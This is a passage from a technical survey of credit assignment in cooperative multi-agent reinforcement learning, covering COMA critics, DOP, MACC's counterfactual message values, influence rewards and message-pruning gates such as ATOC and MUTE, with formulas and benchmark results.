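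In most of their tests, Lyu and colleagues found little difference between centralised and decentralised critics, but where they differed, the centralised critic was usually less stable. In the two-agent version of the tiger problem, agents trained with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door at the first step, while agents with decentralised critics did better. The critics were given histories, so the bias of a state-only critic cannot explain the result. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the centralised critic's noisier updates, because opening the same door at the same moment works only if the teammate behaves predictably. The centralised critic also fell behind as the grid grew in a task where agents had to catch a moving target together.

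### How this fits with COMA's gains

These results appear to conflict with the StarCraft experiments, where centralised critics beat independent ones by a wide margin. Both can be right, partly because the proofs assume critics that have already learned the correct values. During training, a decentralised critic has to average over the changing behaviour of teammates it can't observe. Its estimates may lag further behind the correct values, which would favour the centralised critic despite its noisier updates.

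Foerster and colleagues also gave their centralised critics the true state of the game, while Lyu and colleagues gave both centralised and decentralised critics only histories in their 2021 comparison. The two kinds then did about equally well on SMAC. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues ran COMA itself with several critics, and the state-based one did best on most SMAC maps. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from access to the state rather than from centralisation.

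The theory gives no reason to doubt COMA's lead over the other centralised methods. Those comparisons varied the baseline that the algorithm subtracts, and COMA's baseline removes noise that a centralised critic introduces.

The success of state-based critics on SMAC is more surprising, since a critic that sees only the state can be biased. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls this part of COMA "incorrect". The bias can be large. In Lyu and colleagues' tiger problem example, a state-only critic assigns listening a value of −18.2 before either agent has listened. It assigns the same value after both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, although they are now almost certain to open the right-hand door and earn 20.

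Lyu and colleagues attribute the SMAC results to what its agents can observe. Each agent sees everything within a certain radius, and more distant units rarely affect what it should do next. An agent can therefore play well from its latest observation alone, and its history adds little that the critic needs. The latest observation is less likely to be enough in tasks built around messages, because a listener often has to remember what it heard.

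With exact values, the recommended critic, which combines state and history, has the highest variance of all the options, and a decentralised critic has the lowest. In practice, the combined critic still performed well overall, partly because it is comparatively easy to train. Bias happened to help in one task, where the state-only critic led agents to push a box to a distant target worth 100, while agents with history-based critics settled for a nearer one worth 10.

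### COMA on later benchmarks

COMA's record since 2017 has been mixed. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms, including COMA, on 25 tasks. They tuned every algorithm separately for each environment and gave those that learn only from fresh data, such as COMA, ten times as many samples as those that reuse old data. Kuba and colleagues cite an earlier version of this benchmark as evidence that COMA still has high variance and does badly on the harder SMAC maps. For that reason, they tested their addition to COMA only on easy maps.

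COMA did better in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced MA-POCA, a method for teams whose members can leave or join partway through a task. COMA beat single-agent PPO and came close to MA-POCA on ordinary cooperative tasks, but it fell well behind when agents could die or appear during the task. The comparison covered only four environments, but it suggests that COMA does not always perform as poorly as it did elsewhere.

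Results on StarCraft may also be a poor guide to performance on other kinds of teamwork. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested eleven algorithms, again including COMA, on purely cooperative tasks such as running a kitchen or a warehouse. Many methods that had led on StarCraft or simulated football did worse than standard ones on these tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that much of the skill in StarCraft lies in countering an opponent. Their agents had no explicit communication channels, so even this broader comparison does not show how well COMA assigns credit to messages.

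Kuba and colleagues attribute COMA's difficulties to the agent's own exploration, because a rare action with a large advantage produces a large and noisy update. Their improvements on the easy maps support this explanation, but they don't show that the same noise causes the failures on hard maps. The state-only critic is a less likely cause on SMAC, where it did better than the alternatives. Another possible cause is the difficulty of learning accurate Q-values for joint actions, which a better baseline doesn't fix.

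### Replacing the joint critic

Castellini and colleagues avoid learning Q-values. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes difference rewards directly from the reward function. When that function is unknown, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the reward. Foerster and colleagues note that others had already proposed learned estimates of difference rewards in 2012 and 2015. Castellini and colleagues add the combination with policy gradients.

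Predicting a reward should be easier than predicting a return. The training target is the reward the team has just received, so there is no bootstrapping, and the correct prediction for a given state and joint action stays the same when the agents' policies change. But the network must still generalise to joint actions the team has not tried, and summing sampled rewards over a long task adds noise that an accurate critic would average out.

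Castellini and colleagues compared their approach with COMA in two simulated tasks, one in which rovers had to spread out across landmarks and one in which predators chased a randomly moving prey. They reported that the learned reward network was effective. But even a perfect reward network can't help assign credit to messages, because a message's difference reward is always zero.

DOP takes a different approach and simplifies the critic. Yihan Wang, Beining Han and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients*. Its critic is a weighted sum of one term per agent:

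*Q*(*s*, *u*) = Σⱼ *k*ⱼ(*s*) *Q*ⱼ(*s*, *u*ⱼ) + *c*(*s*)

Here *Q*ⱼ is a learned value for agent *j*'s own action, *k*ⱼ is a learned weight that cannot be negative, and *c* is a term that depends on no one's action. When COMA's formula is applied to this critic, the teammates' terms cancel and leave

*A*ₐ = *k*ₐ(*s*) [*Q*ₐ(*s*, *u*ₐ) − Σᵤ′ πₐ(*u*′) *Q*ₐ(*s*, *u*′)]

The advantage no longer varies with the teammates' current actions, which removes the noise that COMA leaves when agents interact. In the breakfast game, the sum that best fits the rewards under random play gives cereal an advantage of +0.5 whether the teammate picks milk or vodka. Wang and colleagues reported better results than leading value-based and policy-gradient methods on StarCraft and a set of simple navigation tasks.

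The drawback is possible bias, because a sum can't represent a reward that depends on a combination of actions. For the breakfast game, the best-fitting sum predicts 2 for cereal with milk instead of 3, and 1 for cereal with vodka instead of 0. These errors cancel on average if the critic's training data match the agents' current behaviour. But DOP also trains its critic on stored data from earlier policies. If the teammate picked vodka nine times out of ten in those data, the fitted sum would predict 0.6 less for cereal than for pickles. If the teammate now chooses at random, cereal is worth 1 more than pickles.

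Unlike a difference reward, DOP can give credit to a message, because *Q*ₐ predicts the return and so can reflect the listener's later actions. But DOP cannot represent a message's value when it depends on what another agent sends at the same step.

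## MACC: a counterfactual advantage for messages

COMA varies one agent's action while holding its teammates' actions at that step fixed. But a message helps only by changing what teammates do. If teammates received the message before acting, COMA would hold their responses fixed too, and every message would appear equally valuable.

A delay of one step removes this problem because the listener then responds after the actions that COMA holds fixed. The formula could therefore give the speaker sensible credits of +3.2, −4.8 and −0.8. But those credits assumed that the critic's value for each message was already accurate, and the true values change whenever the listener's behavior changes, even when the doors stay the same. If the listener ignores the speaker and always tosses a coin, every message is worth 6. If it opens whichever door the speaker names, "left" is worth 10, and if it has learned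 the opposite code, "left" is worth 2.

A critic that learns message values from returns therefore tends to lag behind changes in the listeners' behavior. The values of physical actions also shift as teammates learn, but most physical actions, unlike messages, have some effect of their own, such as moving a robot closer to a shelf.

*Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2020) proposed multi-agent counterfactual communication (MACC) to avoid this problem. MACC calculates a message's value from the listeners' current policies and a critic that evaluates only physical actions.

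### Two simpler approaches

One alternative is to treat each combination of action and message as a single action and leave COMA unchanged. Vanneste and colleagues did this when they tested COMA on Simple Reference, a task in which two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other can identify. Each agent has five moves and four possible two-bit messages, which makes 20 combinations to try and evaluate.

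Combining the message and the move into one choice also mixes up their credit. Suppose the speaker says "left" while making a move worth 5 more or 5 less than its average move. The combination then has an advantage of +8.2 or −1.8. The average is still +3.2, so there is no bias, but the speaker's moves add noise to the credit for its messages. A separate message policy avoids this because its baseline can hold the move fixed.

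The other alternative is to give messages no credit of their own and train the channel through COMA's credit for actions. Su, Adams and Beling (2020) did this in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication*, with agents that exchange vectors of numbers. Each agent encodes its observation as a vector. A graph convolution layer mixes that vector with those of connected agents, using learned weights for how much to take from each. A second layer lets information travel two links, and a recurrent network turns the result into action probabilities.

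During training, COMA's advantage weights the update for each agent's action, and the derivatives pass back through the layers to the networks that encoded its neighbours' observations. Those networks learn to send whatever helps the receiving agents choose better actions. Like other methods that pass derivatives through the channel, this method doesn't work if the channel carries only discrete symbols.

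Su and colleagues first tested MACC on a simulated traffic junction, where each car sees only the cells around it and a single collision in 40 steps counts as failure. With up to 20 cars on the grid, MACC succeeded in 99.6 per cent of games, compared with 99.1 per cent for COMA without a channel. When cars arrived twice as often, the figures were 99.3 and 99.1 per cent. The channel could add little because COMA already succeeded in almost every game without it. Independent Q-learning with the same channel fell from 98.6 to 94.3 per cent in the heavier traffic. This suggests the training method mattered, although Q-learning differs from COMA in more than credit assignment.

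The agents have more to communicate in the second task. Six machines in a two-stage production line each decide whether to produce, stop or undergo maintenance, and each can observe only its own condition. If the first stage shuts down, the second wastes money by running. Su and colleagues began training with new machines and gradually randomised their initial wear. Profits fell for COMA with and without the channel, but recovered only with it. Q-learning with the channel settled on poorer policies. These results, averaged over five runs, show that a channel can help agents trained with COMA, but they don't measure how well the training distinguishes useful messages from useless ones.

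### Calculating a message's value

In MACC, an agent can have one policy for actions and another for messages. The messages are discrete and arrive one step later. A centralised critic learns *Q*(*s*, *u*), the Q-value of the team's joint physical action, and does not take messages as input. Vanneste and colleagues train the critic on stored experience but resample the next messages and actions from the current policies, so that its targets reflect the agents' current behaviour.

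To value the messages *m* sent at one step, MACC works out how likely each joint action would be at the next step if the agents received *m*, and averages the critic's values accordingly:

*Q*ᵈ(*m*) = Σᵤ′ π(*u*′ | *o*′, *m*) *Q*(*s*′, *u*′)

Here *s*′ is the next state, *o*′ is what the agents observe there, and *u*′ ranges over the agents' possible joint actions. The superscript d stands for the direct effect of messages on actions.

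The message advantage has the same form as COMA's advantage for actions:

*A*ₐ(*m*) = *Q*ᵐ(*m*) − Σₘ′ πₐ(*m*′) *Q*ᵐ(*m*₋ₐ, *m*′)

*Q*ᵐ is the total value of the messages, which equals *Q*ᵈ when no recipient sends messages in response. The sum runs over the messages *m*′ that agent *a* could have sent. The other agents' messages *m*₋ₐ stay fixed, but everyone's next actions can change in response to *m*′. *SCoUT* (2026) instead deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox.

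In the door example, the critic needs to learn only that the left door is worth 10 and the right door 2. The message values then follow from how often the listener opens the door that the speaker names:

| Listener opens the named door | Value of "left" | Value of "right" | Value of silence | Policy average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 70% of the time | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6 | 6.32 | +1.28, −1.92, −0.32 |
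| Always | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6.8 | +3.2, −4.8, −0.8 |

When the listener's policy changes, the message values change with it, and no critic has to relearn them. The calculation also averages over the listener's random choice of action, as an accurate critic would.

MACC still depends on an accurate critic, since any error in the critic's value for the right door carries over to the value of "right". In longer tasks, the critic's predictions still lag behind the agents' changing policies. MACC removes only the lag in learning how recipients respond at the next step.

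The formula assumes that agents act on their current observation and the messages they have just received. A listener with memory might use a message several steps later, and *Q*ᵈ would not include that benefit. MACC also requires access to every agent's policy during training, although Vanneste and colleagues suggest that learned models of the other agents could replace the real policies.

### Messages that prompt other messages

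Some messages affect no physical action directly. Suppose the speaker can reach the listener only through a broker, which hears the speaker and then sends a message of its own. The speaker's message makes no difference to the listener's next action, so its direct value is the same whatever it says. MACC therefore adds a second term:

*Q*ᵐ(*m*) = *Q*ᵈ(*m*) + γ *Q*ᶠ(*m*)

*Q*ᶠ is the expected value of the messages the recipients would send next, and γ discounts it for the extra step. If the broker correctly repeats "left" or "right" 80 per cent of the time and otherwise names the wrong door, this term is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 for the speaker's "left" and 3.6 for "right".

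Each step's message values depend on those of the next step, so Vanneste and colleagues wait until the episode has finished and calculate them backwards. A message sent at the last step arrives too late to prompt another, so its second term is zero. The last step's message values then determine the second term for the step before, and so on back to the start.

The sum counts some later rewards twice, because *Q* already covers everything after the recipients' next actions, so *Q*ᵐ is not an expected return. The duplicated rewards are the same for every message and cancel in the advantage. The backward calculation makes a more serious approximation by evaluating each forwarded message in the state the team actually reached, even if a different original message would also have changed the recipients' actions and so led to another state.

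### Exact sums and samples

The exact version of MACC evaluates every joint action the recipients might take. With four possible messages and six recipients that each have five actions, one sender needs 4 × 5⁶ = 62,500 evaluations at each step. Vanneste and colleagues offer two estimates that need less computation.

The sample-mean version draws *n* joint actions from the recipients' policies and averages their Q-values. The variance of this average is the variance of a single draw's Q-value divided by *n*.

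Agent-based sampling handles one recipient at a time, summing exactly over that recipient's actions while drawing the others' actions at random, and then averages the results over the recipients. In the example, this takes 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 evaluations, and the number grows linearly with team size instead of exponentially. MACC always uses this method for forwarded messages, because the backward calculation has values only for cases in which one agent departs from the messages the team actually sent.

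For the same number of samples, agent-based sampling has the lower variance, because each sample leaves one recipient's choice out of the random draw. Suppose two listeners each open a separate door, worth 10 or 2 to the team, and each chooses by coin toss when no message is sent. The average of two plain draws has a variance of 16, while agent-based sampling with two samples has a variance of 8. With six listeners and six samples, the variances are 16 and 13.3, so the benefit shrinks as the team grows.

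Each agent-based sample also needs more evaluations, 12 in total for six listeners with two doors each. Twelve plain draws would have a variance of only 8. Agent-based sampling keeps its advantage if the critic can output values for all of a recipient's actions in one pass, as COMA's critic does. Neither estimate adds bias, so the remaining bias comes from the critic and from the approximation for forwarded messages.

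### When listeners ignore messages

The first row of the door table shows a deadlock. If the listener ignores the messages, they all have the same value and every advantage is zero. The speaker then gets no learning signal, so its messages remain uninformative and the listener gains nothing by using them. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) describes the same outcome, in which agents disregard the channel and act only on their own observations.

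Messages that gain a slight meaning by accident may not break the deadlock. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the task has a single best policy without communication, a listener should ignore messages that are close to random.

For example, suppose the prize is behind the left door in 60 per cent of games. A listener with no other information should always open the left door. Now suppose the speaker starts naming the correct door 55 per cent of the time. After hearing "right", the listener has a 55 per cent chance of finding the prize on the left, so it should open the left door anyway. Listening helps only once the speaker's accuracy exceeds 60 per cent. Many algorithms also reward randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards meaningless messages.

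MACC tries to break the deadlock from the listener's side. Vanneste and colleagues add a "social loss" to the training of the action policy:

*L* = −(λ / *k*) Σₓ |π(· | *o*, μ) − π(· | *o*, μ with bit *x* flipped)|

μ is the set of incoming messages, *k* is the number of bits in those messages, and λ sets the strength of the loss. The formula flips one bit at a time and measures how much the listener's action probabilities change. Since training minimises the loss, it favours listeners that react. A listener that opens the left door half the time whatever the messages has a difference of zero. If it opens the left door 70 per cent of the time for one value of a bit and 30 per cent for the other, each door's probability changes by 0.4, for a total difference of 0.8.

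The loss does not favour any particular code. A listener that opens the opposite door from the one named does just as well on it as a listener that opens the named door, and the speaker can learn to suit either. But the loss does bias training towards reacting to messages, even when ignoring them would earn more. The method deliberately accepts this bias early on, when a reaction gives the speaker something to learn from. Vanneste and colleagues note that if no message can help the team, the speaker learns to always send the one that produces the best actions.

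Eccles and colleagues had tested a similar "positive listening" loss, which compares the listener's action probabilities with an estimate of what they would be without the messages. They also tried a "positive signalling" loss, which encourages the speaker to send different messages in different situations. In their simpler task, the speaker and listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name their sum. Without communication, the best possible average reward was 0.1. They ran each version 50 times and counted a run as good if its final reward exceeded 0.2.

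No run was good without an added loss. Positive listening raised the share of good runs to 88 per cent, positive signalling to 98 per cent, and both together to 100 per cent. Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much reward each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel. With positive listening, the speaker's potential gain rose before the listener's, as one would expect if a responsive listener gives the speaker a reason to send useful messages.

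In a longer treasure-hunting task, the share of good runs was 28 per cent with neither loss, 64 per cent with positive listening, 84 per cent with positive signalling and 94 per cent with both. Even then, agents often learned only a limited code, such as reporting on just one of four tunnels. These agents learned independently, without a counterfactual critic, so the deadlock is not unique to MACC.

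### Rewarding influence instead of value

A related method also asks how a listener would have acted after other messages, but it does not ask whether the difference helped. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward a speaker for changing what others do:

*c*(*m*) = Σⱼ KL[π(*u*ⱼ | *m*) ‖ π(*u*ⱼ)]

The first distribution in the brackets gives listener *j*'s action probabilities after the message *m*. The second averages those probabilities over the messages the speaker could have sent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second and is zero if they are the same.

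For an obedient listener, the average probability of opening the left door is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The influence rewards are then very different from MACC's advantages:

| Message | Influence reward | MACC advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0.51 | +3.2 |
| "right" | 0.92 | −4.8 |
| nothing | 0.02 | −0.8 |

The harmful message, "right", gets the largest influence reward because the speaker says it less often than "left", so hearing it moves the listener further from its usual behaviour. The reward would be the same if the prize were behind the other door.

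Jaques and colleagues argue that the problem corrects itself. Their listeners choose actions only to earn rewards from the environment, so they should learn to ignore a speaker whose messages don't help them. A speaker could then influence them only by sending useful information. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on repeated interaction, because a listener that meets a speaker only once can't learn to distrust it.

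They tested the idea with five agents in two apple-gathering games. Unlike a team in COMA or MACC, the agents had separate rewards, but they did better collectively if they cooperated. In one of the games, Cleanup, somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow. For most of training, agents with the influence reward collected more apples than agents whose message policies learned from the environment's reward alone. The best setting for Cleanup gave the message policy no environmental reward.

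Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in the other game, Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but successful training could raise both influence and reward without one causing the other.

Eccles and colleagues found no benefit from the influence reward in their own tasks. None of 50 runs on the digit task was good, and the reward did not significantly improve results in the treasure hunt. They point out that the most influential message for a given listener need not depend on what the speaker sees. The reward also can't help the speaker break the deadlock, because no message influences a listener that ignores them all. *PIMAEX* (2025) continues this line of work by using counterfactual messages to reward agents for influencing one another's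 behaviour.

MACC uses the same kind of information about listeners' responses but multiplies the action probabilities by Q-values. A message that greatly changes listeners' behaviour therefore gets credit only if the critic predicts a higher return.

### Results on communication tasks

Vanneste and colleagues compared MACC with COMA and MADDPG on four simulated navigation tasks. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains each actor by passing derivatives through a centralised critic. In Speaker Listener, a task from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the speaker knows the colour of the correct landmark out of three, and the listener has to go to that landmark. The reward falls as the listener's distance from it increases. The agents score about −35 if the listener walks to a point between the landmarks, which needs no communication,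 and about −15 if they use a good code.

The other tasks are Simple Reference, a version with three listeners, and one where a broker has to relay the speaker's messages. The table gives average scores over the last 10 per cent of training. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better.

| Method | Speaker Listener | Simple Reference | Three listeners | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACC, exact | −14.1 | −14.6 | −14.0 | −23.9 |
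| MACC, exact, no social loss | −14.0 | −14.4 | −21.2 | −33.7 |
| MACC, sample mean | −17.2 | −14.5 | −14.8 | −23.7 |
| MACC, agent-based | −14.1 | −14.3 | −14.7 | −23.7 |
| COMA | −28.2 | −56.0 | −30.5 | −33.8 |
| MADDPG | −25.2 | −37.8 | −37.6 | −34.2 |

These averages come from only three runs per method, because Vanneste and colleagues ran each method five times and dropped the best and worst runs. If a method fails in one of its five runs, dropping the worst run hides that failure, and such failures are one of the main difficulties in learning to communicate.

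Speaker Listener offers the cleanest comparison with COMA because the speaker only talks and the listener only moves, so COMA doesn't have to handle combinations of moves and messages. MACC without the social loss still scored 14 points higher than COMA, which supports calculating message values instead of learning them. COMA found a basic code sooner, though, because MACC's speaker had to wait for the listener to start responding.

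On Simple Reference, COMA's score of −56.0 is well below what agents could achieve without communicating, so its agents had failed to learn sensible movement as well. Vanneste and colleagues attribute this failure to the 20 combined options, unclear credit and the changing meaning of messages, but the comparison can't separate these causes.

COMA also did badly on Speaker Listener in a separate benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, who tuned every algorithm on that task. It scored −26.5, close to its score in the MACC experiments. But MADDPG scored −12.7, far better than the −25.2 that Vanneste and colleagues report. They had used MADDPG's original settings while tuning the other methods, so much of MACC's lead over MADDPG may come from tuning. QMIX, which combines the agents' separate Q-values into a team value, scored −11.6 in the same benchmark. The MADDPG and QMIX scores show that agents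 can do well on Speaker Listener without a counterfactual advantage for messages.

Removing the social loss slowed training on Speaker Listener and Simple Reference but didn't change the final score. The loss mattered more with three listeners. In the broker task, MACC without the loss did about as badly as agents that don't communicate. Even with the loss, MACC learned only a basic code there, which Vanneste and colleagues describe as a local optimum.

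They then used a simpler matrix task to test larger teams. Each agent receives a 0 or a 1 and has to say whether all the agents have the same number, which is true half the time. The team's reward is the fraction of agents that answer correctly, so guessing earns 0.5.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACC, exact | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MACC, exact, no social loss | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
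| MACC, sample mean | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| MACC, agent-based | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With six agents, the social loss raised the reward from 0.74 ± 0.20 to 0.98 ± 0.02 and made it much more consistent. The two sampling methods gave rewards of 0.90 ± 0.11 and 0.82 ± 0.13, a difference too small to trust. This test compared only versions of MACC, not COMA or MADDPG.

### Larger groups of listeners

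Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues found in *Multi-Agent Communication using Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2023) that the joint critic soon becomes the bottleneck as listeners are added. They again used one speaker and several listeners, with agent-based sampling. MACC with a centralised critic learned a good code with one listener but not with two. With four, its score fell to about −400, which meant the listeners had not even learned to move sensibly. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier success with three listeners, and it suggests that MACC's performance depends heavily on implementation and tuning.

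Their remedy replaces the critic with the reward function, as Castellini and colleagues had done for actions. A message's own difference reward is always zero, so the method works out how the message would change the listeners' actions and then adds up the rewards for those actions. It succeeded with as many as eight listeners when it had the true reward function. With a learned reward function, it outperformed the centralised critic but failed with eight listeners. The calculation uses the states that the agents visited, so it leaves out the effect of different actions on later states. This omission probably matters little when each listener only has to move closer to its landmark at every step.

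*Distributed Critics using Counterfactual Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from the same group, keeps return predictions but gives each agent its own critic. During training, the critics share observations and actions, and their advantages add up to the team's advantage. Each critic can learn to ignore teammates that don't affect its agent. With one speaker and three, six or nine listeners, this method outperformed versions of MACC with three kinds of centralised critic.

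The result was worse when the agents did not share network weights. Listeners then responded differently to the same message, and the speaker struggled to find a code that worked for all of them.

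## MUTE and message gates: comparing value with and without a message

COMA and MACC help a speaker learn which message to prefer. When messages use up bandwidth or battery power, the speaker also has to decide whether to send one at all. A gate is a rule or small network that makes this decision. In principle, it needs only leave-one-out credit, which is the expected return with the message minus the expected return without it. The speaker should send the message if this difference is larger than the penalty for sending it. In the door example, "left" is worth 10 and silence is worth 6, so the speaker should say "left" if the penalty is less than 4.

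An inaccurate value for silence does more harm here than in a policy-gradient baseline, because it can reverse the gate's decision. If the critic values silence at 9 instead of 6, the credit for "left" falls from 4 to 1, and a speaker with a penalty of 2 per message wrongly stays silent.

### The value of communication

Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, write the rule for two agents as

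VoC = Σ *P*(*s*ⱼ) [*V*\*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) − *C* − *V*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)]

Agent *i* knows its own state *s*ᵢ but has only probabilities for its teammate's state *s*ⱼ. *V* is the expected return if both agents keep to their current plans, *V*\* is the expected return if they share their states and make a new plan, and *C* is the cost of communicating. The value of communication (VoC) is the average of *V*\* − *V* − *C* over the teammate's possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Agent *i* communicates if the VoC is above zero.

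Becker and colleagues calculate these values from a complete model of the task, so the values contain no critic error. The rule still goes wrong because each agent assumes that nobody else will communicate and that there will be no later chance to do so. Suppose agent 1 is equally likely to find a sample of type A or type B, and agent 2 plans to collect an A. The team earns 12 if the samples match and 2 if they don't. On finding a B, agent 1 expects to gain 10 minus the cost by communicating. Agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 found, so it expects to gain 5 minus the cost by asking. If the cost is below 5, agent 2 always asks, even though half the time its plan needs no change and the rest of the time agent 1 would have told it anyway.

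In another of their examples, one agent's decision to communicate is worth 2 and the other's is worth 1, but the two together are worth −1 because both agents count the same benefit. Choosing the communication policies jointly removes this error. Comparing the value of communicating now with the value of waiting a step reduces the other error.

### ATOC's labels

When no model of the task is available, a critic can supply the values. In ATOC (attentional communication), which Jiang and Lu (2018) introduced in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, a gate decides every 15 steps whether an agent should form a group with others nearby. The members pool their information and then act. The critic estimates how much the pooling helped:

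Δ*Q*ᵢ = (1/|*G*ᵢ|) Σⱼ [*Q*(*o*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) − *Q*(*o*ⱼ, *ā*ⱼ)]

Here *G*ᵢ is the group that agent *i* formed, *o*ⱼ is what member *j* observes, *a*ⱼ is its action after pooling, and *ā*ⱼ is the action its policy would have chosen alone. At the end of each episode, ATOC rescales the differences so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The gate trains on these rescaled differences as labels, learning to output a high probability of communicating where the label is high.

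After rescaling, the labels no longer show whether communication helped, did harm or made no difference. Differences of −3, −1 and 0 become labels of 0, 0.67 and 1, so the gate learns to communicate where communication made no difference, because it did harm elsewhere. The label also measures the effect of the whole exchange, so it can't show which member's message helped.

### Pruning messages to a quota

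Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning*, give each agent's gate its own label:

Δ*Q*ᵢ = *Q*(*o*, (*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)) − *Q*(*o*, (*ā*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ))

The label is 1 if this difference exceeds a threshold *T* and 0 otherwise. The gate learns to predict the label from the agent's own observations, and the agent sends its message when the predicted probability is above 0.5.

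Only agent *i*'s own action differs between the two terms. The label therefore measures how much the agent gains from the messages it receives, although the gate controls what it sends. *Learning Multi-agent Communication under Limited-bandwidth Restriction for Internet Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the method in which a closed gate also blocks the agent's incoming message. The speaker at the doors only sends messages, so its difference would always be zero and its gate would be trained to stay closed for any threshold of zero or more. The label makes more sense when the agents that need information also have information to send, as with cars approaching the same junction.

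Mao and colleagues offer two ways to set *T*. To prune 70 per cent of messages, they set *T* at the 70th percentile of recent differences. Alternatively, *T* can be a moving average of the differences. In most of their experiments, the newest difference has a weight of 0.8 in this average, so the label mostly depends on whether communication helps more now than it did at the previous training step. Neither threshold accounts for the resources a message uses. The percentile threshold controls how much bandwidth the agents use, but it prunes the same share of messages however many are useful.

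Mao and colleagues tested quotas on routers that divide internet traffic among several paths. On the simplest network, pruning 24 per cent of the messages raised the reward by 14 per cent, which suggests that some messages were only noise. Pruning 67 per cent lowered the reward by 9 per cent, pruning 87 per cent lowered it by 19 per cent, and removing every message lowered it by 59 per cent. In a test of the moving average, cars at a junction sent 24 to 30 per cent of their messages and earned a higher reward than cars that sent them all. They also collided more often, but long delays reduced the reward more than collisions did in this task. No method learned the task on the largest routing network, so the critic's values were useless as labels and the number of messages sent was almost random.

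*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) also trains a gate, but on influence. In its method, I2C, an agent learns to request a teammate's observation when knowing that teammate's action would shift its own action distribution by more than a set KL divergence. I2C computes both distributions, with and without that knowledge, from the critic's Q-values, but the divergence between them only loosely reflects how much the shift affects return. In a navigation task with seven agents, I2C agents occupied 6.1 of the seven landmarks on average, compared with 4.7 for agents that consulted every teammate they could see.

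### MUTE's counterfactual message value

MUTE (Message Unlearning for Targeted Efficiency) starts with a team that has already learned to coordinate with unlimited messages, and then removes the least valuable ones. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, define the Counterfactual Message Value of agent *i*'s broadcast as

Δ*Q*ᵢ = *Q*\*(τ, *a*) − *Q*\*(τ, (*a*ᵢ, *ã*₋ᵢ))

*Q*\* is the trained critic, τ stands for the agents' histories, and *a* is the joint action they choose after receiving all the messages. *ã*₋ᵢ contains the actions the other agents would choose if agent *i*'s message were masked for all of them. MUTE keeps the sender's action fixed, whereas Mao and colleagues change the sender's action and keep the readers' actions fixed. For "left" in the door example, their comparison gives 0 and MUTE's gives 4.

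MUTE's critic combines the agents' own action values, and each agent picks the action with the highest value. The definition doesn't specify whether the critic receives the masked message when it evaluates the second term. If it does, the critic has the same inputs for both terms, so the actions chosen with all the messages must score at least as high as any others, and the credit can never be negative. A message that misled both the critic and the agents reading it would then look useful.

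Calculating the credits for *n* agents takes on the order of *n*(*n* − 1) network evaluations per step, so Zuo and colleagues train an estimator to predict all the credits in one pass. The estimator uses attention, a mechanism that lets the prediction for each message depend on the other messages, because a message is worth less if another agent has sent the same information. The order of the messages makes no difference. The training targets are the credits from the formula, and fitting many of them averages out the noise from any random choices the readers make. Adding the true state to the estimator's inputs did not raise win rates in three tests.

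### How MUTE removes messages

The unlearning phase adjusts the agents' policies and message generators with two losses. The sparsity loss shrinks every message whose estimated value is at or below λ times the running average of the estimates, which at the default of λ = 1 means every message of average value or less. It penalises the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in these messages, which tends to push the numbers all the way to zero. The anchoring loss penalises differences between each agent's action values and those in a frozen copy of the original team.

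This threshold is relative, like a quota. Suppose the speaker at the doors has learned to say "left" every time. Each message is then worth 4, which is also the average, so the sparsity loss acts on all of them. Only the anchoring loss can protect them. It also has to protect duplicate messages, which each score zero because removing one leaves the other in place.

The anchoring loss can preserve information, as Zuo and colleagues intend, only if the frozen network keeps receiving the original messages. The printed formula instead gives the current and frozen networks the same messages. Taken literally, it would keep the loss at zero even if every message vanished, as long as the readers did not change.

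They also derive a limit on the return that pruning can lose:

*J*(π\*) − *J*(π) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) E[2ε + *k*(λ + δ) + *L* Σ‖*m*ᵢ‖²]

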